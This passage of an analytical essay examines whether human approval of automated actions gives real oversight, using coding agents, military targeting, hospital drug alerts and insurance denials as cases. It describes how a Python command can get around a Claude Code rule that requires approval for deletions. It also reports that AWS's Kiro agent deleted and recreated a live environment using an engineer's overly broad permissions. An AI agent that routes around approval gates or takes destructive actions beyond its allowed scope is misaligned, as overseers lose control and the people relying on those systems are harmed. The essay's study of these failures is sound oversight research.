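Claude Code's rules match the text of a command. Suppose a developer wants a prompt before the agent deletes anything, but has allowed every command that starts with "python". If the agent tries to delete a folder with the usual delete command, the developer gets a prompt. But if it uses a line of Python to delete the same folder, the allow rule applies and the command runs without a prompt.

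The same method works for almost any other action. A Python program can read passwords, send files to another computer or run any other command. The agent needn't be trying to evade the rule, because writing a short program is an ordinary way to get a job done. On an autonomy graph, the deletion step would still have its gate, but an unreviewed path would lead around it. The online shop would have the same problem if it required approval for refunds above $50 but let the agent run any program on the payment server.

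A rule that forbids deletion has the same weakness if it names only the delete command. A reviewer has to know what a Python program does to judge the command that runs it, so Gomes and McPeak let Cursor's checker open the program's file before deciding.

Broad rules also make the approval statistics harder to interpret. A session in Manual mode may look closely supervised in the records even when most of the agent's consequential actions run without review through an allowed Python command.

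### What vendors changed at once

Changes by vendors have been larger and faster than the drift among users. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to OpenAI, Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Cursor has made its version of this mode the default for new users, and Gomes and McPeak found that only about 7% of chats using it were interrupted.

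The share of Claude Code sessions that were fully auto-approved took hundreds of sessions to double. Changing the default can have a similar effect on everyone who updates the software, and it also makes later records harder to interpret. Before August, users who stopped approving actions had chosen to do so, but a user in auto mode today may simply never have opened the settings.

### Harm in flagged sessions

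Anthropic also used its records to compare how much harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It took sessions from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, choosing those from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's database.

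Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least this severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety system flags each kind. In this hypothetical example, the two modes cause exactly the same amount of harm:

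| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto-mode sessions might get more flags because they run longer. The bias could also go the other way, since a longer session gives the agent more chances to do damage. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell without knowing how many sessions ran in each mode and how many were flagged.

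Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, sessions with manual approval will contain more damage to live systems even if approval prevents some of it. Some of the harmful actions in Manual mode may also have run under a broad allow rule, in which case nobody approved them.

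The grading may also make auto mode look safer than it is. The grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, and auto mode's classifier makes most of its known mistakes on this question. If the grader makes the same mistakes, it will tend to accept the harmful actions that the classifier wrongly let through. Having people grade a sample without knowing which mode was used would test for this.

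The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, although it is evidence against the fear that auto mode makes serious accidents much more common. Anthropic could run a better test with data it probably already has, because subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans got the new default in August, before enterprise customers did. If harm per session fell in the first group but not the second, the drop would be much less likely to be due to differences in who chooses which mode.

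### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have recorded people clicking past warnings for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for example about an allergy or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Overriding it is equivalent to approving an agent's action at a prompt.

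*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the early research and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were correct. The software may warn about an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely, or about an interaction that the doctor already plans to monitor.

This research is useful for agents because, in some studies, reviewers used patients' records to judge the overrides. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 53%. Reviewers considered 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate on average, but the result depended heavily on the type of alert.

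| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

The doctors overrode both kinds of alert at similar rates, but they were nearly always right to ignore one kind and nearly always wrong to ignore the other. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would miss this difference. Likewise, a company that knows only that its staff approve 97% of an agent's requests could miss that they judge file edits well and database changes badly.

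In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. The inappropriate ones were about six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from the drug. Most overrides can therefore be justified, even when the override rate is high, while the unjustified minority still accounts for much of the harm.

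Using hospital records, Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same patient visit. But the researchers found no steady decline over time in how often clinicians accepted newly introduced reminders. If people respond to agents' approval prompts the same way, the number of prompts in a day may matter more than how many months someone has been answering them, and reducing that number could restore some of the lost attention.

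The comparison is limited because a drug alert appears when the software has found a possible problem with a specific order, while many agent prompts appear only because the action is of a certain type. Doctors should therefore have more reason to stop at an alert than programmers have at a typical prompt. The doctor also wrote the order and knows why, while the programmer is judging a command that the agent chose.

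### What an approval log leaves out

An "approved" log entry could come from someone who understood the command, someone who read it but misunderstood it, or someone who clicked without looking. The time between the prompt and the click can identify some extreme cases, since nobody reads a 30-line script in one second. But after a two-minute gap, the person may have read the command carefully or just been away from the screen.

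Records of activity have the same problem. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on data from companies that use Claude Code, classed a turn as having low supervision if the user was active for at most 30% of it. That described 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest. But a turn in this data ends when the user steps in, so the user almost inevitably does little during a very long one. Someone who watched the screen closely for an hour without typing would also be classed as providing low supervision. Jellyfish notes that it can't tell from its data whether a person was stopping the agent or giving it more information.

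The share of an agent's code that users keep is no easier to interpret than the share of its actions they approve. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote practically everything, and 56% when they shared the writing. The agent's work may have been better when it wrote practically everything, or users may have checked it less closely. There is some reason for concern, because an automatic scan found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in that code as in code from shared sessions.

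The hospital researchers could separate good overrides from bad ones only because the patient's record still contained the allergies, test results and earlier prescriptions that the doctor should have considered. The equivalent for an agent is a record of each action and of the information available to the reviewer at the time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

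## Case reports from war: Patriot, Lavender and Maven

Armed forces don't publish logs of who approved which attack, so most public evidence about human review in wartime comes from inquiries and journalism after something goes wrong. British and American inquiries examined how Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The public account of Lavender, an Israeli program that rated people in Gaza as possible militants, depends on anonymous officers. The Pentagon has investigated the 2026 bombing of an Iranian school but has not released its findings.

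### Patriot crews and a false missile

Patriot is a US Army system that launches missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software follows objects on radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the crew stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

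The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software defined such missiles broadly, covering types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly wasn't working. The battery also lacked a full link to the wider air defence network because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

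The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They saw a symbol for a missile heading towards them, received no friendly reply, and had few ways to get a second opinion. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Nobody seems to have ordered the second launch. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The battery's launchers were on standby, so they couldn't fire. An officer ordered them to "ready" as a precaution, and the system launched because it was in automatic mode. The officer apparently thought of the order as preparation, but standby had been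 the only thing preventing a launch.

### Prepared for a different war

In its 2005 report *Patriot System Performance*, the Defense Science Board examined the shootdowns. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky, and that the way Patriot operated did not suit the war. The system was largely automatic, which made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to consider each launch. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

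With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very accurate classifier produces a lot of false alarms. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Two of the 11 objects that Patriot actually shot at in these engagements were friendly aircraft.

Operators had little time to decide once a missile appeared on the screen, but the Army had chosen the operating style and training years earlier, for the fast missile war it expected. The expected pace of fighting can therefore affect human review before any fighting starts. A company could make the same mistake by setting its agents' approval rules for its busiest day and keeping them all year.

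The Board noted that the identification problem had already come up in many training exercises without leading to a lasting fix. This resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, where people got used to a known fault because it hadn't yet caused a disaster, though the Board didn't study how the Army had come to tolerate the problem.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years and led a study of its crews after the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames both the design and the training. Engineers automated much of the operators' job without thinking enough about what operators would still have to do. Set drills taught crews the correct sequence of steps but not how to recognise situations the software was likely to misjudge. Hawley argues that supervising an automatic weapon requires more expertise than operating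 a manual one, whereas armies often expect automation to reduce the training they need.

His explanation fits the laboratory findings on automation bias, and he knew the system unusually well. But the missing communications and broken identification equipment would have made it hard even for an expert to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The case is good evidence that the crew had poor information, but weaker evidence that a more sceptical crew would have held fire.

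### The Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, does a similar job to the Army's Patriot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They argue that the Army emphasised trust in a largely automatic system, while the Navy gave crews several modes and taught them to choose one for the situation.

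Scharre describes four Aegis modes. In three, a person has to fire, though the system does more of the preparation in some than in others. In the fourth, "Auto-Special", the ship fires at anything that meets its programmed criteria unless someone intervenes. Crews can write those criteria, called doctrine statements, for particular threats, so a ship could respond automatically to fast, low missiles from one direction while a person decides about everything else.

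This is close to a separate autonomy setting for each kind of action. It lets the captain reserve automatic fire for attacks too fast for a person to respond to. It also requires the crew to think beforehand about what the system will do, so its actions may surprise them less.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the modes, because ships and land batteries face different threats, have different crews and operate near different numbers of aircraft. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft are also so rare that one or two incidents can change the comparison.

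Aegis crews have made fatal mistakes too. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy overhauled its training afterwards, so some of the care that CSET admires came after the shootdown.

In December 2024, a month after CSET published its comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found crew mistakes and problems with the equipment for tracking friendly aircraft. Several modes and a careful doctrine may still reduce errors, but they don't prevent a crew from misreading the situation.

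### Lavender's moving threshold

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand experience of AI in targeting. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people.

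The sources said that about two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The army then let officers use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence for each person. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

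If this is accurate, the review could catch very few errors. Hamas's fighters are men, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. But most of the people Lavender wrongly marked were presumably men whose phones or contacts resembled those of militants, and checking their sex would not have exposed those mistakes.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the 20-second reviews. An officer who approves 60 people a day at that speed spends only 20 minutes on it. The officer may have had a lot of other work, but Abraham's sources also said that the army didn't consider junior militants worth more of its analysts' time. On that account, brief review was a policy for a whole class of targets, so giving officers fewer names might not have made them spend longer on each one.

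According to the sources, the army also changed the rating threshold that determined how many people Lavender marked, and attacked people with lower ratings on days with too few targets. One officer said superiors constantly demanded more targets. At times the definition of a Hamas operative was so broad that the software flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

Lowering the threshold lengthens the list and can also make it less accurate. Suppose 10,000 people have ratings of 90 or above, and 90% of them are militants. Another 10,000 have ratings from 80 to 89, and 60% of them are. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list but raise the number of people wrongly marked from 1,000 to 5,000, so the 90% accuracy found in the early sample would no longer apply.

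The sample was a limited test of Lavender's accuracy, even at the original threshold. If it contained 300 names, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 93%. The checkers also compared Lavender's results with other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

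Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as identifying a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which *The Guardian* later reported, the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and applied a threshold. He said people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it credible that Israel had such a rating system, but it doesn't confirm how the army used it in Gaza or how long anyone spent on a target.

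The testimony of six officers with direct experience is substantial evidence, particularly where they agree, and they risked punishment by speaking. But readers can't check who they were, which units they served in or whether other units worked differently. The "20 seconds" comes from an officer's memory of their own work, not a measured average. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the threshold's history and the times of approvals, but it has published neither.

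### What is established about Minab

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven, its main targeting software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, citing Pentagon data. On the first day, 28 February, a strike destroyed much of Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran.

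Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. The conflict-monitoring group Airwars produced the most carefully documented count, identifying 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. The military opened a formal investigation in March, and early evidence pointed to a U.S. missile, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). But by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

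Satellite images show how the mistake could have happened. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall appeared between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times. Just Security notes that the Guard's buildings on the same block were a lawful target. A reviewer therefore had to judge the individual building, because knowing that the compound was military wasn't enough.

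Nobody has publicly established what Maven did with this target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had identified the school. The Pentagon hasn't published an answer, and as of early December it appears not to have released its findings.

### Seconds per target

The strike rate allows a rough estimate of how long people could have spent on each target. If N reviewers are on duty around the clock and do nothing else, and each target gets one review, the average is:

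review time per target = N × 86,400 seconds ÷ targets per day

The table uses staffing levels of one, ten and a thousand people on duty. The one person might be a commander who personally approves every strike. Ten is half of the 20-person cell from the army's Maven exercises, assuming two 12-hour shifts, and a thousand is half of the older Iraq war cell on the same assumption. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the figure of 5,000 targets a day to the book *Project Maven*, as a claim about what Maven can now support, but no one reported that rate in Iran.

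| Targets per day | One person on duty | Ten on duty | 1,000 on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 70 hours |
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

Reviewers also eat, answer messages and deal with urgent cases. If half their time goes to review, ten people on duty have about seven minutes per target on the first day. If two people must review each target, that time halves again.

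But much of the work may have happened before the war. The school was already on an American target list, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. If ten people on duty had five extra days to review the first 1,000 targets, the average would rise from 14 minutes per target to 86. Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed these targets or when they began, so the calculation can't show that anyone spent 86 seconds on the school.

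The time available to review each target depends heavily on staffing. At 1,000 targets a day, a large enough cell could have someone spend a full day on each one, but a commander approving them all alone would have less than a minute and a half for each. In both cases, the military could truthfully report that a person approved every strike.

Published figures also mix up targets that software proposed with targets that forces struck. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS writes that Maven helped strike more than 1,000. Writers have probably used one figure for two different things, because if both claims were true of the same targets, people would have rejected almost none. The number of proposals that people rejected would be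 much more informative, but it isn't public.

### What officials told the press

Most of the explanation for the Minab strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon has not published its report, so readers have only the parts those officials chose to describe. Some headlines still present this explanation as the Pentagon's own conclusion. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), for example, describes what the investigation "found".

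According to these officials, US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but the correction never reached the main targeting database (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). The *Los Angeles Times* also reported that investigators had found that an analyst's note was missed and that systems didn't share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

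The people who approved the strike may never have received the analyst's warning, so it may be unfair to call it an "ignored warning", as some accounts do. Erfan (2026) says in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a system with no connection to the main database. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but it summarises Bloomberg's report in detail.

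More time might not have helped the reviewers. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. A person could study the database entry for 14 minutes or an hour and still approve the target. The online shop's clerk has the same problem when the agent has opened the wrong order. The unreviewed step at Minab was the upkeep of the database record, which had not been updated for years.

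Analysts could have requested a comparison of images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Time pressure might have mattered, because a rushed reviewer has less chance to ask for evidence that isn't already on the screen. Bloomberg's sources said that the order for a large assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. With Maven, work that had taken hours took minutes.

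The officials also said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. Missing a problem because Maven didn't flag it would be an omission error, like those the students made in the flight simulator. To confirm that this happened, investigators would need to know whether the people reviewing this target shared that expectation.

Another layer of review had mostly disappeared before the war. According to Erfan's summary, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. On the first day, one person working a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Ten people dividing the targets among them would have had about seven minutes for each.

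No one has reported that a change to an autonomy setting in Maven caused this. A person still had to approve the strike, which would satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons if the directive applied. The review became less thorough because of an old database, a staffing decision and an order to strike quickly, none of which would appear on a list of the software's permissions.

### Palantir's reply

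Palantir, which builds Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Erfan. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

The first point reasonably answers anyone who blames Maven for the outdated record, which a government agency kept. It is a weaker answer to the report that staff expected a warning. Palantir would share some responsibility if its training or screens encouraged that expectation. If staff simply assumed it, the military should have taught them what Maven didn't check. Public evidence doesn't show which is true.

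After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change shows that Palantir thought such a check was feasible and useful, but not that Maven had malfunctioned in February. The new functions could also strengthen the habit they are meant to compensate for, because reviewers who know that Maven checks for outdated records have a better reason to feel reassured when it flags nothing.

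### Delays in publishing the findings

Since at least July, senior lawmakers have pressed the Pentagon to publish the investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a separate intelligence review connected to the strike, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for months. It was still unpublished on 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

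The delay affects both accountability for the strike and the choice of remedy, which depends on the cause. If the cause was an unconnected database, the remedy is to connect it and recheck other old entries. If reviewers relied on warnings that Maven was never built to give, they need different training. If they had no time to ask for new images, the commander needs more reviewers or fewer targets per day. Partial leaks make it easy for each side to choose the explanation it prefers.

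### What these cases can show about cause

Either the Tornado or the Minab case is enough to show that having a person approve an attack doesn't by itself prevent a terrible mistake. Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An inquiry with access to the people and equipment can also trace the steps that led to a failure, as the British one did. It is much harder to tell from one failure whether automation or tempo made such mistakes more common.

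American forces made similar mistakes before the Iran war. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. If false assumptions and poor checking were enough to cause those deaths, they might have been enough at Minab too.

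But speed can increase the number of mistakes even if each decision is as good as before. If one strike in 1,000 hits the wrong place, a campaign of 1,300 strikes will have about one such error and a campaign of 13,000 will have about 13. If better software halved the error rate, the larger campaign would still have six or seven. So if the campaign was larger because the software was faster, AI could have made each strike more accurate and still led to more civilian deaths.

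After American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a spokesperson said the military couldn't tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning, according to Airwars. Without a record of which strikes used machine learning, nobody can compare their error rate with that of other strikes.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such mistakes if it just copies existing military work. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. His point applies to approvals as well as strikes, because a military that doesn't review past approvals can't know whether its reviewers catch anything.

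The most useful evidence about Minab would come from the other targets on the list. Investigators could check how many of the first 1,000 proposed targets had outdated records and how many of those the reviewers removed before the bombing began. If they removed 20 and missed only the school, the review was working fairly well despite a terrible failure. If they removed none, the approvals were probably close to a formality, and the school was where this did the most harm.

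## Case reports from companies and public bodies, and the legal test of real review

A court can order a company to hand over its approval records, while armed forces can keep theirs secret. The best-documented dispute over whether a required review took place concerns Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's software is much simpler than an AI agent, but its doctors' job was similar to that of a clerk at an approval gate.

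### Cigna's 300,000 denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it will pay for with each illness. Software compares each claim with the list and marks mismatches for denial, and a doctor signs the denials. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

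Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by Cigna and the patients suing it, the company also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Cigna says doctors approve a denial only after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

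Even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong, the number of denials limits how long the reviews could have taken. A Cigna spreadsheet showed one doctor rejecting 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working 40 hours a week on nothing else, the doctor would have had ten seconds for each. This limit depends on the spreadsheet's count being right, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the spreadsheet.

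A doctor may be able to reread two codes and a policy in ten seconds, but the software has already compared those. The doctor adds something mainly by considering what the software left out, such as the patient's history.

Careful review would also have made many of these denials unprofitable. Former executives said that rejecting a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. In 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim, which a review costing a few hundred dollars would have used up. The savings from PxDx therefore depended on very cheap review from the beginning, unlike the safeguards Rasmussen and Snook described, which weaken over time.

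Cigna's best defence is that its coverage policies, which it says are based on peer-reviewed research, already contain the medical judgment. It also says that the list lets it pay correctly coded claims faster, and that a denial never stops treatment because the review happens afterwards. The first argument also justifies letting the online shop pay small refunds automatically once a manager has chosen the limit. But Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, whereas the shop doesn't tell customers that a clerk considered each small refund.

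One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision about seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably spent more than a second or two on the case, so more time alone didn't correct the mistake.

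Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials without further review. According to a congressional committee chair cited in a later ProPublica article, about 80% of appealed denials under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans are overturned. That figure is weak evidence about PxDx, because those denials came from a different process and patients probably appeal the least convincing ones.

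### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using its PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading on 31 March 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he wrote that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide just because a medical director "pushes the button".

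The judge let some of the patients pursue two claims, one that Cigna broke its duty to manage the plans in their members' interest and one under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients dropped out because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims.

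The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he considered only whether the patients' allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. He didn't decide how carefully Cigna's doctors had reviewed insurance claims. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) mistakenly calls the ruling a partial summary judgment, which would mean that he had weighed the evidence on the main legal claims.

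The case is still far from a decision. Another patient withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent everyone in the same position, and March 2027 for the last written argument on that question. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

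The most useful number in those pages would be the share of PxDx's proposed denials that doctors refused to sign. If they refused 5%, someone was examining claims, but if they refused none in 300,000, the signature was almost certainly a formality, unless the list was practically never wrong.

The parties also disagree about what PxDx is. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm". Hilton quotes a company statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A rule for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although most people wouldn't call it AI. How PxDx is classified can determine which laws apply, but it doesn't affect whether a doctor looked at the claim.

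### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, this figure doesn't measure how careful the review was. The reasons the clerks gave for leaving the result alone are more informative: lack of time, fear of their superiors' reaction and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland ended the system in 2019 after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it, but the ruling was about whether the rules belonged in a statute, not about the quality of the clerks' review.

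### Kiro and the deleted environment

AWS advises its customers to require approval for high-risk agent actions. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, AWS engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their AWS spending, for 13 hours. The disruption affected only one region, in mainland China.

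The newspaper relied on four anonymous people for this account. Amazon confirms the disruption but blames "user error", specifically an access role that someone had configured wrongly. At least three controls could have stopped the deletion:

| Control | What happened, according to the public accounts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's own approval prompt | It asks before every action by default, but nobody has said whether it did here | The user, who configures what Kiro may do |
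| The engineer's access role | It was broader than expected, and Kiro had the same access | Whoever manages access at AWS |
| A second person's approval | AWS normally required it, but the engineers didn't need it here | AWS |

Kiro was therefore able to make the deletion because it had inherited the engineer's permissions. No public account names the person who made the role too broad. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", which suggests that they had loosened Kiro's approval prompts or switched them off. But they could also have approved the deletion at a prompt without understanding what it would do.

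Amazon said in its February 2026 statement that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. An engineer with that role could indeed have deleted the environment, but engineers seldom choose to fix a live system by deleting it, and according to the newspaper's sources, the agent did. A narrower role or a better choice by the agent would have prevented the outage, so calling it only a user error leaves out part of the cause. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures.

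The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer, had caused an earlier disruption. The newspaper reported that Amazon acknowledged this incident and said it hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The two sides therefore seem to disagree mainly about which part of the company it affected.

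After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and added staff training. Mandatory review closed the gap that had let an agent with an engineer's permissions skip the second approval, though two reviewers can still come to rely on each other to catch mistakes.

### Amazon's shopping site

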